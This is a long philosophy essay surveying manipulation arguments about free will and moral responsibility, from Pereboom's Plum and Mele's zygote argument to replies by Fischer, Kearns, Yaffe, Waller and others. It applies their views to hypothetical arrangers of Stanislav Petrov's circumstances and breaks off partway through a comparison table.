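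Mele thinks that people stay responsible after such changes only if they could freely accept or reject them. McKenna answers that the changes often bypass this ability, and that we hold the people responsible anyway. Pereboom admits that our reaction to Ann counts against his view, although he can still celebrate what she has made of her life.

McKenna adds that judgements about Ann should carry more weight than judgements about Case 1, because we learned to hold people responsible in a world where genes, families and accidents form their characters, not one where teams of neuroscientists press buttons. That seems reasonable, but familiar judgements can be wrong too. Pereboom follows Spinoza in suspecting that people think themselves free because they don't know what causes their choices. We can see the main cause of Ann's outlook, but nothing in her story implies that her childhood left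 her only one possible future, and a neutral inquirer needs to consider that possibility.

Even if the arguments for and against Plum's responsibility are equally strong, Moore thinks that compatibilists are at a disadvantage to libertarians. Unlike libertarians, compatibilists have to explain why people aren't excused when factors beyond their control settle everything they do. Moore concedes that libertarians have problems of their own, such as explaining why an undetermined choice isn't just luck, so their advantage would be on this point only.

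### What Ernie's parents had in mind

Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed* (2011), treats Mele's argument in a similar way. He starts with a couple whose contraception fails and who decide to have the baby, Ernie. The world is deterministic, and thirty years later Ernie does something that meets whatever conditions compatibilists set for acting freely. Fischer is inclined to think Ernie is responsible for it. He grants that others will disagree, but he thinks it obvious that the failed contraception makes no difference to whether Ernie is responsible.

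Fischer then changes what the parents had in mind. In successive versions, they wanted a baby, had detailed hopes for him, chose when to conceive in the belief that this would ensure a particular action thirty years later, and finally intended Ernie to perform that action. Fischer finds no reason at any step to change his verdict on Ernie. He argues that if the parents' intentions are irrelevant, so are Diana's.

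Treating John and Mary's case like Diana's is more questionable than it looks. John and Mary act on a belief that they might have held just as confidently if it had been false. Diana has worked out what will happen, and she would have built a different zygote if this one weren't going to produce the result she wanted.

Fischer's other example avoids this problem by beginning with a robot. Mary goes to a clinic where zygotes are scarce. A random-number generator selects her over another patient, and a robot with no conscious states installs a zygote in her while she sleeps. Everything that follows is deterministic, and the zygote grows into Ernie. Now suppose Diana slips into the clinic and installs the same zygote herself, knowing what Ernie will do and intending him to do it. Fischer does not see how replacing the robot with Diana could make any difference to Ernie's responsibility.

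Fischer doesn't claim to have proved that Ernie is responsible. A reader who starts with the robot case will probably end up blaming Ernie even in Diana's case, while a reader who starts with Diana's may end up excusing him even in the robot case. Mele's no-difference premise implies that Ernie is responsible in both cases or in neither, but it doesn't settle which. Fischer calls this a *dialectical stalemate* and compares it to the argument about scepticism. If we start from the fact that we can't rule out being brains in vats, we conclude that we know very little, but if we start from everyday certainties, we conclude that we know a great deal.

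Fischer also denies that Mele's argument makes compatibilism harder to accept. In his view, compatibilists only have to accept that Ernie is responsible in a case no different from the ordinary ones in which they already hold people responsible. This will reassure compatibilists more than undecided readers whom Diana's story has convinced that ordinary cases are more troubling than they looked. McKenna goes further than Fischer. He thinks compatibilists can safely argue that Ernie acts freely, because apart from its first moments, Ernie's life is like the lives of real people, about whom our judgements are fairly reliable.

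### Kearns's dilemma

Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, thinks compatibilists don't have to decide whether Ernie is responsible. He asks whether Ernie's lack of freedom is supposed to be explained by determinism, by Diana's manipulation, or by the two together. An incompatibilist can't assume it is determinism, because that is what she is trying to prove. If the explanation requires both, then determinism is not enough by itself, and Bernie, whom nobody planned, may be free.

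To test whether manipulation alone could make Ernie unfree, Kearns imagines an indeterministic world in which Diana's zygote has a flaw. Every few seconds there is a small chance that Ernie will become incapacitated. He will do everything Diana planned unless this happens, and it never does. This Ernie may be unfree because of Diana, but that gives us no reason to think Bernie is unfree too. Mele's defence of the no-difference premise relied on the past and the laws settling everything Ernie does, and in this world they don't.

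An incompatibilist might instead say that Ernie is obviously unfree and leave the reason open. In that case, Kearns argues, it should be possible to take away the successful manipulation and still find him unfree. He offers four deterministic stories:

- Diana miscalculates, and Ernie leads a life nothing like the one she planned.
- Diana could predict Ernie's life, but she doesn't, and she has no plans for him.
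- Ernie does what Diana planned, but only because he discovers that she created him and is grateful.
- Ernie discovers her plan, rebels and lives an entirely different life.

Kearns thinks that only committed incompatibilists would call any of these Ernies unfree. If he is right, our reaction to the original story depended on Diana's secret success, and we can learn little from it about people whom nobody manipulated. He counts this as neither a hard-line nor a soft-line reply. He even suggests that the rebel's case might be the start of an argument for compatibilism, because we hold the rebel responsible even though his world is deterministic.

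Pereboom could answer that the manipulation helps us notice what makes Ernie unfree but isn't itself what makes him so. Engineers spread dye on metal to find cracks that the dye didn't cause. Stories about manipulators might reveal determinism's effect on responsibility in the same way, whereas Kearns's rebel distracts us from it. We watch him throw off Diana's plan and forget that the past and the laws of nature settled his rebellion too. This seems a fair answer to Kearns's claim that either the manipulation makes Ernie unfree or the argument doesn't need it. But an incompatibilist then has to show that our reaction to Ernie detects determinism and not just Diana's involvement. Pereboom attempts this with his machine that has no designer, which supports Matheson's view that a great deal depends on that case.

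### The view from inside

Moore also discusses a hard-line reply by Sofia Jeppsson, who thinks that we should judge people from their own perspective, not from a detached one that includes only causes. One of her examples is the Hologram Doctor in the television series *Star Trek: Voyager*, who runs on a program that an engineer wrote. Viewers follow the Doctor's reasoning from his perspective, and they don't feel that the program excuses him. Pereboom, by contrast, describes Plum briefly and from outside, so readers attend to what caused his choice.

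Even if Plum knew that the neuroscientists had manipulated him, he would still have to weigh the money against White's life to decide what to do. If he concluded that his decision would be a sham and that he might as well do nothing, he would have decided to spare her.

Moore objects that both perspectives are accurate, so nobody may ignore the outside one. Even friends sometimes need the outside perspective. If Joanne is suddenly more flirtatious than usual, a friend may help her by telling her that alcohol is the cause. Moore also imagines a scientist who stimulates Plum's brain so that he seems to be walking on a beach when he is in a chair in her laboratory. Moore thinks we shouldn't take Plum's word for whether he is free, just as we don't take his word for where he is.

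The beach comparison proves less than Moore wants. The Plum on the imaginary beach is wrong about his surroundings, but the Plum who kills White correctly believes that he wants her money and is killing her to get it. At most, he wrongly believes that nothing outside him produced this desire, and compatibilists don't say that responsibility requires desires without outside causes.

Moore then argues from what he calls the *Body Manipulator*, beginning with cases in which even a hard-liner couldn't hold Plum responsible. A scientist attaches a device to Plum's arm. When she presses a button, his arm rises and his finger pulls the trigger of a gun, killing White while Plum looks on, bewildered. Next she moves the device to the motor neurons in his brain, which send signals to his muscles. He still isn't responsible. She then moves it into his cerebral cortex, where it makes him reason selfishly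 and want White dead, and at the same time sets off the motor neurons. Moore holds that she has now manipulated him twice over, and that Plum is, if anything, less responsible than before. Moore considers this last case equivalent to Case 1.

In Case 1, Plum kills White because of his selfish reasoning. The case of the scientist's button is not quite equivalent, because if the button produces both the desire and the movement of the person's arm, the desire may play no part in causing the movement.

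Moore gives a more careful version, in which the scientist moves her device back one neuron at a time. At first Plum shoots because an intention comes to him from nowhere. With the device a little further back, he has selfish reasons for shooting, but the scientist has suppressed his moral reasoning. Then he has moral reasons too, but the selfish ones outweigh them. Finally, she stimulates the part of his brain that makes him identify with his desire to kill. Moore asks why one more electrical intervention should make an innocent man guilty.

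Hard-liners can reply that the interventions change what Plum is able to do. No moral consideration could have stopped him after the early interventions, but a strong enough one would have after the later ones. That difference matters to compatibilists regardless of who caused it. They may disagree over exactly when Plum becomes responsible, but a difference can be real without a sharp boundary, like the one between dusk and night.

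Maria Sekatskaya's series of cases runs in the opposite direction, from ordinary influence to direct manipulation. Moore describes and criticises it. In the first case, a colleague gives Plum some information that makes him want to kill White, and he does. In the second, a neuroscientist posing as the colleague gives him the same information. In later cases she makes him hallucinate the conversation, then implants a false memory of it, and finally produces the desire directly, with no conversation. Sekatskaya holds that Plum is responsible in every case.

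Moore replies that, at worst, his series and hers cancel out. He thinks he can do better by asking in each case whether forces beyond Plum's control completely caused him to act. If the colleague had a scanner showing that Plum's brain responded to their conversation in a wholly deterministic way, Moore would excuse Plum even in the first case. But this test just applies incompatibilism to the conversation, so anyone undecided about incompatibilism has no reason to use it. Most people would also need a lot of persuading to excuse a murderer because of something a colleague told him.

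### What people judge when someone asks them

So far both sides have relied on what "we" think about Plum and Ernie. Chandra Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* reports two studies of what ordinary people think, and why. Incompatibilists say that people who find a manipulated agent unfree are reacting to his lack of ultimate control over his actions, while many compatibilists say that these people believe the manipulation has damaged his mind. Sripada doubts that philosophers can settle this by reflection, because readers fill in a short story in different ways and psychologists have found that people are bad at identifying what causes their own reactions.

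He looked at two kinds of damage. A person suffers from *corrupted information* if the manipulator has distorted the information he bases his decision on. A person suffers from *deep-self discordance* if the manipulator has given him new attitudes that conflict with his real values. Many readers may suspect that Plum, like nearly everyone, abhors killing deep down, whatever Pereboom stipulates.

Sripada's participants read about a man who kills a woman. They judged him less free and less responsible if an evil scientist had manipulated him into it than if the scientist had never carried out his plan. How unfree they judged him depended on how much they thought the manipulation had impaired him. Sripada concludes that the results strongly support the compatibilists.

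This conclusion depends on inferring, from people's answers to several questions, which answers depend on which others. Björnsson notes in *Outsourcing the Deep Self* that critics had challenged Sripada's earlier work of this kind. Rose and colleagues objected to Sripada's use of structural equation modelling, a statistical method for estimating which related judgements influence which others, and Cova and Naar argued that his model made wrong predictions.

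Other researchers varied the stories themselves, and Murray and Lombrozo (2016) summarise several of these studies in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*. In 2013 Feltz tested Pereboom's own four cases (direct implanting of desires, genetic programming, cultural training and plain determinism) and found that ratings of free will, responsibility and blame differed significantly across all of them. When Feltz replaced the manipulator with a brain tumour, people excused the agent significantly less. His participants evidently did not share Pereboom's view that it makes no difference whether the cause is an agent or something mindless.

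Jonathan Phillips and Alex Shaw found something similar in a story about a government and workers who attack a village. People blamed the workers less when the government had intentionally manipulated them than when its influence was unintentional or did not go to plan. Phillips told the Yale Daily News that the effect came from the manipulator's intentions and how people reason about causes. The government's plan seems to have mattered, although a reader who learns that a government meant to provoke an attack may also assume that it used more effective means.

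Murray and Lombrozo tried to separate such features in seven experiments. They wrote six stories, each a chain of five events ending in a death. In one, Cedric is having breakfast outdoors when a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, and he jumps up and knocks the table over onto Cedric, who hits his head and dies. In another version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, splashing the businessman, who would rather kill someone than be scalded. Other versions replace the businessman with a dog.

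The first experiment had 480 participants, recruited online, after the researchers excluded another 144, mostly for failing comprehension checks or giving incomplete responses. Each participant read one version of one story, with about twenty people per version. They rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that each character was morally responsible, exercised free will, deserved blame and caused the death. As in earlier studies, people held the manipulated agent less responsible.

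That comparison changes many things at once, since the tourist, unlike a pigeon, has a mind, a plan and a drug. The other six experiments isolate one feature each. They vary whether the chain of events starts with a human being, whether he acts intentionally, whether he foresees the effect, whether he intends the second person's action, and whether he intends that action to cause the death. In the seventh, he intends all of this, and the experiment varies whether he brings it about by altering the second person's environment or by bypassing the second person's mental states, as the drug does.

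Of the features tested, bypassing reduced responsibility the most. Several others had some effect, including any intentional influence on another person, but Murray and Lombrozo suspect that some of these effects have little to do with manipulation as such.

On this evidence, both the plan and the damage affect people's judgements, and the damage seems to affect them more. Determinism by itself appears to matter less. Murray and Nahmias suggested in 2014 that most people think determinism threatens free will only when they confuse it with bypassing, in which their own beliefs and decisions would make no difference to what they do. That year, Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter also found that people distinguish perfect prediction of someone's behaviour from manipulation.

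These findings affect how much Plum's story can prove, but they don't show that he is responsible, because most people could be wrong about him. Pereboom needs readers to excuse a man whose capacities are all in order. If they excuse Plum because they imagine that his reasoning is damaged, they are not judging the man Pereboom describes. If they imagine that he has a desperate craving to kill, like the businessman's, many compatibilist accounts would excuse him too. Surveys also count everyone's opinion equally, whereas McKenna wants the reactions of people who are open-minded about determinism, and Mele trusts the considered judgements of agnostics who have thought about freedom for a long time. Surveys about manipulated agents would be irrelevant to an argument for incompatibilism that relied on a general principle instead of stories.

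Andrew Latham and Hannah Tierney have proposed another difference between manipulation and determinism, which is that a manipulator singles out one person, while determinism applies to everyone equally. Moore answers by imagining billions of manipulators, each assigned to a different person, and finds that still nobody seems responsible. A superintelligence that arranged everybody's circumstances would remove the difference more simply.

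### Petrov under a hard line

McKenna and Fischer argue that people who meet the compatibilist conditions are responsible, so their replies apply to Petrov only as long as the arranger leaves his reasoning intact.

The bare foreseer gives a hard-liner almost nothing to do, because its knowledge changes neither Petrov's reasons nor his ability to weigh them.

A one-off arranger adds a plan, which Fischer considers irrelevant to Petrov's responsibility. Seating the engineer beside him has the same form as Sekatskaya's first two cases. Changing your mind over lunch is also a familiar experience, so by McKenna's standard our judgement about Petrov is more reliable than our judgement about Plum and the button. Petrov should therefore keep his credit. If the arranger had the engineer invent his complaints about the satellites, Petrov would still have reasoned well, but he would have acted on a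 falsehood, and a compatibilist might give him less credit because of what he didn't know.

With a standing arranger, responsibility may depend on what the arranger has to do to get its way. If Petrov keeps quiet after the first conversation, a hard-liner will treat him just as before. But suppose he keeps reaching for the telephone, and the arranger sends in one colleague after another and keeps away anyone who trusts the satellites. By the end, Petrov's information is corrupted in Sripada's sense. He might still be responsible, but a hard-liner can no longer assume that his capacity to judge the evidence is intact.

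The lifelong arranger puts Petrov in Ann's position, except that someone chose his formative experiences. If Ann is responsible for acting on a value she acquired at her parent's bedside, a hard-liner should hold Petrov responsible for acting on the distrust of alarms he acquired from his teachers. But how the arranger taught him matters. Sripada suggests that a real manipulator who wanted a child to grow up and kill Mrs. White would have to let him hear only bad reports of her and hide from him how horrific killing is. A lifelong arranger could do this without touching the child's brain, and the resulting adult might fail the compatibilist conditions. McKenna mentions Robert Harris, who murdered two teenage boys after a childhood of extraordinary abuse, and whom many people hesitate to hold fully responsible. Petrov would be a harder case for the hard-liner if his arranger had taught him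 distrust through cruelty rather than through sceptical teachers.

Someone who takes a hard line on Petrov can still condemn the arranger. Police officers who set up a crime to see whether a suspect will commit it also arrange someone's circumstances, though only once, and Murray and Lombrozo note that the law allows weaker punishment in cases of entrapment. That might reflect a belief that the suspect was less responsible, but it could also be meant to restrain the police. Moore imagines an aspiring actress, Jenni, who hesitates when a casting agent makes it clear that she must sleep with him to get a part. He slips her a pill that slightly strengthens her desperation for the job, and she agrees. Moore thinks she is unfree. A hard-liner could answer that the agent wronged her and had no valid consent, even if she was responsible for her choice. By the same reasoning, Petrov could deserve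 full praise for keeping quiet and still have a complaint against the machine that chose his lunch companion without telling him why.

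## Does it matter that somebody planned the act?

Fischer found no reason to change his verdict on Ernie when he replaced Diana with a mindless robot. Other compatibilists think Ernie is less responsible than Bernie, or not responsible at all, because only Ernie is carrying out somebody else's plan, though the two men may have identical zygotes, upbringings and thoughts. De Marco and Cyr call such views *manipulator-focused* in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*.

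A manipulator-focused view is a soft-line reply, because it rejects the no-difference premise, which holds that manipulated people and ordinary determined people don't differ in any way that matters for responsibility. Pereboom counts the absence of intentional manipulation as a prominent soft-line condition on responsibility. In *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, Schlosser argues that rejecting the no-difference premise helps compatibilists more than calling Ernie responsible does, because it stops critics from saying that ordinary determined people are no more responsible than he is.

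Excusing Ernie need not mean that his responsibility passes to Diana. Philosophers sometimes stipulate that the manipulator is not responsible for anything either, in case readers assume that it does. Views that excuse Ernie because somebody planned his act cannot excuse someone whose values a freak storm changed overnight. This is an obvious drawback, which defenders of these views often accept.

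The defenders disagree about what it is in the manipulator's involvement that matters, and so they also disagree about arrangers.

### A captor who would correct his captive

Gideon Yaffe's version, from 2003, concerns manipulators with ordinary human powers. Someone shuts a child in a dark room from a very early age and conditions him to be docile, so that he will never try to overthrow a certain monarch. Another child suffers the same confinement and conditioning through misfortune. Yaffe thinks the captive is less free than the unlucky child because the captor *tracks* how he develops. If the captive had begun to respond to reasons in some other way, the captor would have put him back on course, whereas nobody would have corrected the unlucky child, and he would have turned out differently.

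Yaffe claims that manipulation undermines freedom by limiting a person's pattern of response to reasons more strictly than neutral causes do, so that fewer lives are open to a captive. Tracking doesn't require an intention, and Yaffe thinks a robotic tutor could do it, but it does require the power to succeed. A monarch who is determined to prevent his prisoner's rescue, but can't control his servants well enough to stop it, does not undermine the prisoner's freedom. Garnett (2015), in *Freedom and Indoctrination*, also begins from ordinary indoctrination. He argues that it deprives people of *social autonomy*, a kind of freedom compatible with determinism, and that the same idea explains the more fanciful cases.

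De Marco and Cyr call a manipulator *online* if it monitors the victim after intervening, stands ready to intervene again, and could do so fairly reliably. A standing arranger is online by definition. But if Sally's psychologists all died as soon as they finished their work, or Diana died as soon as she made the zygote, neither Sally nor Ernie would seem any freer. Yaffe could answer that manipulators this powerful do their tracking in advance. If Diana has already allowed for everything that might divert Ernie from her plan, she has ruled out his living any other way and doesn't need to watch him.

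Frankfurt's intervener raises a different problem for Yaffe. Suppose a neuroscientist monitors Frank's brain, ready to step in, but never has to. Frank has fewer lives open to him, just as the captive does, yet many philosophers hold Frank responsible because he would have deliberated in exactly the same way if nobody had been watching. Yaffe could avoid this problem by requiring that the manipulator actually intervene, as the manipulators in all his own cases do.

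### Intending the act and bringing it about

Robyn Repko Waller made intervention an explicit condition in 2014. On her view, a person deserves less blame or praise for an act than she otherwise would if:

1. another agent effectively intends that she do it;
2. that agent brings it about, by intervening, that she does it; and
3. she did not intentionally bring it about that the agent has this intention.

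Waller allows two readings of when an intention is effective. On the weaker reading, the intended act only has to occur. On the stronger reading, the manipulator must also have succeeded intentionally rather than by a fluke. The third clause deals with people who arrange their own manipulation. If a smoker hires a hypnotist to make her give up, the hypnotist's intention doesn't reduce the credit she deserves for giving up.

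Waller's condition covers Ernie, whether or not Diana dies after making the zygote, but not Frank, because his neuroscientist never intervened. It also covers much milder cases. Mele describes Carl, who has promised himself not to snack for six months. About once a day, a manipulator flashes subliminal messages that give Carl a resistible urge to snack, and he gives in about one time in twenty. Carl meets all three clauses of the condition. So does a man who eats a chocolate bar after a friend remarks that he has been cranky lately and suggests one.

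Waller points out that the reduction in such cases may be very small. De Marco and Cyr object that nothing in her three clauses makes it small for Carl and large for Ernie. She answers that Carl's manipulator intends one kind of act, while Diana's design dictates everything Ernie ever does. They reply that Diana might care about a single act and not about the rest. This reply works if the size of the reduction depends on how much of Ernie's behavior Diana cared about, but Waller could say it depends on how much of his life Diana's intervention shaped. She would then need to add a clause about the size of the effect.

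De Marco and Cyr also invented three variations on Sally's story in which the psychologists' plan goes wrong or falls short:

- In *Extra Killing*, a second neighbour, Henry, sees Sally disposing of George's body, and she kills him too. The psychologists had planned no further than George's death and did not foresee Henry's.
- In *Wrong Killing*, the psychologists are less skilled. They mean Sally to kill George, but she kills Henry instead.
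- In *Wrong Manipulee*, they do everything correctly at the wrong address. They meant to make a woman called Hallie kill her neighbour Steve, but they alter Sally, who kills George.

Anyone who excused Sally in the original story will probably excuse her in all three. But nobody else intended these acts, so Waller's first clause fails. Waller could loosen it and say that the better an act fits the manipulator's intention, the less responsible the person is. Killing Henry partly fits the intention, because it is a killing. But suppose the psychologists had been trying to make somebody bake a pie for a neighbour and had made Sally a murderer by mistake. The act would not fit their intention at all, and Sally would seem no more responsible for it.

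These cases count against the view that only another agent's plan excuses Sally. Waller's condition doesn't commit her to that view, because it gives one reason a person can deserve less and allows for others, such as having had one's values erased overnight. But if she adds such a reason, the psychologists' plan explains little in Sally's case and matters mainly in Ernie's.

### Whose idea it was

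Eric Christian Barnes proposed in 2015 that freedom requires the potential for creativity. On his account, a person acts freely only if, in at least one nearby possible world (possibly the actual one), he acts in a way that his community has not communicated to him. A community communicates an act to him when a member grasps the idea of it, intends him to grasp it too, and transmits the information that makes up the idea. Barnes counts Diana as part of Ernie's community because she directly shapes his development. He concludes that Ernie lacks the potential for creativity, while Bernie has it.

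Diana does not seem to communicate anything by assembling a zygote. Barnes says his definition excludes pointing someone towards a sign one did not make, and dropping a few hints and waiting for the person to work out the rest. De Marco and Cyr doubt that any definition could exclude both and still include what Diana does. They also use the accidental killings as an objection to Barnes, since nobody communicated those acts to Sally.

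The exclusions matter even more for arrangers, because arrangers mostly direct people towards information that others produced. The engineer tells Petrov that the satellites are unreliable, but neither he nor the arranger tells Petrov to withhold a report, and Petrov's orders were to make one. On Barnes's definition, withholding it was Petrov's own idea, so the arranger did not deprive him of creativity by choosing where he sat.

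### Being somebody's tool

Marcela Herdova argued in 2021 that Ernie is neither free nor responsible because he is Diana's tool. She does not define a tool by strict conditions. Instead, she lists typical marks, and holds that if enough of them are present, they remove a person's freedom or responsibility, or at least significantly reduce it. In her account, one agent is the tool of another to the extent that:

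- the other intentionally ensures that he acts in certain ways, covertly, without his consent, and not merely by omission;
- the other has a vested interest in his acting in these ways;
- he would not have acted so, or had the psychological profile he has, if the other had not intentionally brought it about;
- if the other had wanted him to do or think something else, he would have done so;
- the other bypasses his rational faculties, or puts him in a situation where they recommend only one course of action, or gives him exactly the faculties that suit the other's purposes;
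- the relationship is not reciprocal, so that he does not in turn make the other act or think as the other does.

Ernie has all six marks. The fifth describes arrangers almost explicitly, since someone can put a person in a situation where only one course is reasonable without altering his mind. But a host who wants everyone to go home may do the same by quietly turning off the heating. He acts covertly and in his own interest, and soon the only reasonable thing to do is leave. The guests still leave freely, and the cold doesn't excuse a guest who takes somebody else's coat.

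De Marco and Cyr make a similar objection with Carl, who has every mark except the one about what he would otherwise have done and been like. Herdova's list therefore makes Carl a better candidate for an excuse than Sally in Wrong Killing. In Extra Killing, at most two marks apply to the murder of Henry. The psychologists could have had Sally do something else, and she has no influence over them. Both also apply to Frank and his neuroscientist. If these two marks excuse Sally, they excuse Frank too, and if they don't, Herdova's account gives Sally no excuse for killing Henry.

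### The cause that holds up best

Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias took a different approach in 2017. They used a theory on which one thing causes another if changing the first, and nothing else, would change the second. An act has many causes in this sense. Its *source* is the cause with the strongest link to it, and Deery and Nahmias hold that people are free and responsible only if the source of their acts lies in their own psychology.

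The strength of a link depends on what Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, call its reliability and stability. One link is more *reliable* than another if, with the background conditions held fixed, it predicts the effect across a wider range of changes to the cause. An expert darts player's decisions are reliably linked to where her darts land, because a different decision would send the dart to a different place. One link is more *stable* than another if it still predicts the effect across a wider range of changes to the background. A shot to the heart is linked to death more stably than a shot to the leg, because a nearby ambulance would save more people shot in the leg than in the heart.

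To apply this, Deery and Nahmias compare two men who each find a wallet containing $500 and the owner's identity card, think it over, and keep the money. Danny was born in the ordinary way, but Diana designed Manny's zygote so that he would keep the money. Tierney and Glick explain the test by changing the background. Danny's decision would still have led to the theft in rain or snow, but not if a police officer had suddenly appeared. The same is true of Manny's decision. Diana, however, would have foreseen the officer and designed the zygote differently, so that Manny took the money anyway. She is therefore the source of his theft, because her decision would have led to it even when his would not. Nothing in Danny's past is connected to his theft in a comparable way.

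Marius Usher, who also explains responsibility through the stability of causes, disagrees about Diana because she acted thirty years before the theft and could not respond if we now added rain on that day. Tierney and Glick reply that Usher has confused a change in the background with an intervention. On their view, we should imagine a world in which it rains that day and ask whether Diana's decision would still lead to the theft. It would, because in that world she would have planned for rain. They seem right about how the test works, but it then counts preparations Diana never had to make toward the stability of her decision as a cause.

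Their own objection is that the most reliable cause of an act may not be the most stable one. A mafia boss hires an assassin to kill an enemy. The assassin's decision is more reliably linked to the murder, because she settles when and how it happens, but the boss's decision is more stably linked to it. A cold or a good film on television might put off an assassin who killed for fun, but this one has been paid, and the boss could hire someone else if she failed. Neither decision has both the more reliable and the more stable link, so on the strict definition the murder has no source and nobody is responsible for it.

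Tierney and Glick consider several repairs. If winning on either count is enough to be a source, the boss and the assassin are both sources, but so is Manny, since Deery and Nahmias concede that he and Diana are equally reliable causes of the theft. Manny then no longer differs from Danny. If stability takes priority, Manny is still excused, but a pothole could be the source of a crash that a distracted driver also caused, and the driver would escape blame too, which is absurd. If being a source is a matter of degree, Manny's decision is as much a source as Danny's, whatever Diana did, so Manny loses his excuse.

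De Marco and Cyr add an objection about luck. Mac is driving to his next victim with a machine that can replace a person's values. A coffee cup falls on the button just as the machine happens to point at a passing bus, and it replaces the values of Claudia, a sweet-natured woman asleep on board. She goes home and kills her neighbour. The slightest change on the road would have spared her, so her own decision is apparently the source of the killing, and she has no excuse. But suppose Claudia was the victim Mac was on his way to see, and he would have used the machine on her at home if the cup had not fallen. Then Mac's plan is linked to the killing more stably than anything in Claudia's mind, and she seems to have an excuse, even though the same accident changed her in both cases.

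### One arranged situation, or all of them

Schlosser comes closest to asking about arrangers directly. He points out that Diana could not control Ernie's whole life through the properties of a single cell unless those properties fitted every situation he would meet. To show how such control could work, he imagines a Diana who watches over Ernie and changes his circumstances as he grows up. The original Diana achieves the same result by fitting the zygote to the circumstances beforehand, which Schlosser calls *indirect manipulation*.

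His test case is Eduard, who was conceived and grew up without Diana's involvement. She knows that he will make a promise and break it in certain circumstances, and she arranges them. Schlosser thinks that if Eduard would be responsible after meeting the same circumstances by chance, he is responsible here too. But he denies that arranging circumstances never matters, and he distinguishes three kinds:

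- *Eliciting* circumstances merely bring out the character a person already has.
- *Transformative* circumstances change a person in ways for which he is at least partly responsible.
- *Formative* circumstances, common in childhood, shape him in ways for which he is clearly not responsible.

Schlosser thinks Diana could arrange every eliciting circumstance in Eduard's life without affecting his responsibility. Arranging some of the formative or transformative circumstances might affect it, depending on the details. If she arranged all of them so that he would perform certain acts, he would be neither free nor responsible.

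These verdicts are attractive, and they explain why a chocolate bar and a goddess seem so different. But Schlosser supports them mostly with his own intuition. Fischer could ask him to compare the fully arranged Eduard with one who met exactly the same circumstances by chance, and to name something the arranged one lacks. Schlosser answers that the plan relates Eduard's nature to his circumstances in a way that chance does not. He admits that current compatibilist theories may have no condition that captures this, but he doesn't think adding one would be ad hoc, because both sides have always agreed that manipulation tends to undermine freedom. They have not agreed, though, that designing someone from the start does so, and the new condition would have to cover cases of that kind.

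Buckareff's claim that Plum doesn't act intentionally covers only direct manipulation, as in Pereboom's first case. He sets aside the cases that involve Plum's programming or upbringing, and the zygote argument, though he is sympathetic to views like Waller's and Herdova's about such cases.

His account still bears on arrangers that are machines. Buckareff argues that if a surgeon programmed an implant to carry out the surgeon's intentions, the implant would undermine the patient's agency just as the surgeon would, even though the implant intends nothing. So a machine that directly manipulated Petrov's brain for its designers could still undermine his agency even if it had no intentions of its own.

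Pereboom observes that learning that the home team lost can make a fan more selfish, and that we hold him responsible anyway. Buckareff replies that the fan is responding to his surroundings, and that nobody is steering his deliberation towards a particular result. If an arranger made sure the fan heard the score in order to get a selfish decision out of him, the fan would still be responding to his surroundings, but somebody would be steering his deliberation. Buckareff's theory of agency seems to give more weight to the fan's responsiveness, because it requires a person to guide his own deliberation by responding to his reasons and his environment, and the fan still does so. Petrov likewise acts intentionally after talking to the engineer, but this leaves open whether he acts freely.

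### An unexpected telephone call

The test that Deery and Nahmias propose is easier to judge when applied to a single night. Petrov has eaten breakfast beside the engineer, seen the five missiles and decided to treat them as a fault. Now suppose the background is different, and a general who couldn't sleep telephones to ask whether the satellites are showing anything. (The general and the breakfast are both invented.) Petrov can keep quiet when nobody asks, but he can't lie to a general, so he tells him about the missiles.

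Petrov's own reasoning no longer leads him to stay silent, so his decision is not perfectly stable. He would have made the same decision under many other changes, such as bad weather or a nervous junior officer.

The bare foreseer is no better a candidate for the source of Petrov's act. It seated him beside the engineer because that was the only free chair, and it would have done the same on a night when the general was going to ring. Its choice of chair led to the silence only through Petrov's decision, so anything that kept the decision from producing the silence would have kept the choice from producing it too. A sore throat that kept the engineer from talking would also have prevented the choice from leading to the silence, so the source of the act is Petrov.

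For a one-off arranger, the verdict depends on whether the arranger expected the call. If it predicts people well but did not know that the general would be awake, its plan fails when Petrov's resolve does, and Petrov is again the source. Deery and Nahmias take a hard line when a manipulator cannot ensure the result, so Petrov would keep his credit. If the arranger knows everything Diana knows, it would have planned for the call, perhaps by seating Petrov beside an old friend whose stories would have taught him to lie to generals. Its plan would then produce his silence even where his own reasoning would not. Whether any agent could know so much is a separate question, and in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias deny that determinism implies that one could.

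A standing arranger doesn't need to foresee the call. When the telephone rings, it sends in a colleague who reminds Petrov what happened the last time somebody reported a fault as an attack. The arranger has to persuade him, because if it cut the line instead, the general would still hear nothing, but Petrov would no longer be keeping quiet of his own accord. As long as the arranger can find persuasive colleagues quickly enough, Petrov's silence is more stably linked to its plan than to anything he has decided.

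A lifelong arranger is like a one-off arranger in this respect. If it foresaw the call, it could have raised a boy capable of lying to generals. If it did not foresee the call and had stopped interfering by 1983, the call would have defeated its plan.

Reliability is the other half of the test, and Petrov's decision is the more reliable cause. He could have decided to report the missiles, wait ten minutes or ask a radar station, and he would have done whichever he decided. An arranger who can only choose the people around Petrov might get silence or a report, but probably not much else. Diana could design a different man for each result she wanted, so she ties with Manny on reliability. An arranger who has to work with Petrov as he is would lose to him on reliability even when it wins on stability, as the mafia boss does with the assassin. On the strict definition, Petrov's silence would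 have no source, and nobody would deserve credit for it.

Giving priority to stability avoids this, but then Petrov's credit depends on what the arranger would have done about a call that was never made. Deery and Nahmias agree that Frank is responsible, because a neuroscientist who does nothing is not an actual cause of his choice. But seating Petrov beside an engineer is an actual cause of his silence, so from then on the arranger's readiness to intervene reduces his credit. The seating by itself is an ordinary influence, and the readiness by itself makes no difference. The two could still reduce Petrov's credit together, but Deery and Nahmias would need to explain why, and so would Yaffe once he requires an actual intervention.

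### The four arrangers compared

The table gives each view's verdict on Petrov's credit for keeping quiet. It assumes that the engineer and the colleagues tell him the truth.

| View | Bare foreseer | One-off arranger | Standing arranger | Lifelong arranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaffe: tracking | Full credit | Full credit, unless near-perfect foresight counts as tracking | Reduced, if holding him to one act counts as limiting his response to reasons | Reduced, if it corrects him when he strays |
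| Waller: effective intention | Full credit | Reduced | Reduced | Reduced |
| Barnes: creativity | Full credit | Full credit | Full credit, as long as nobody tells him to keep quiet | Unclear, because shaping him may count as communicating |
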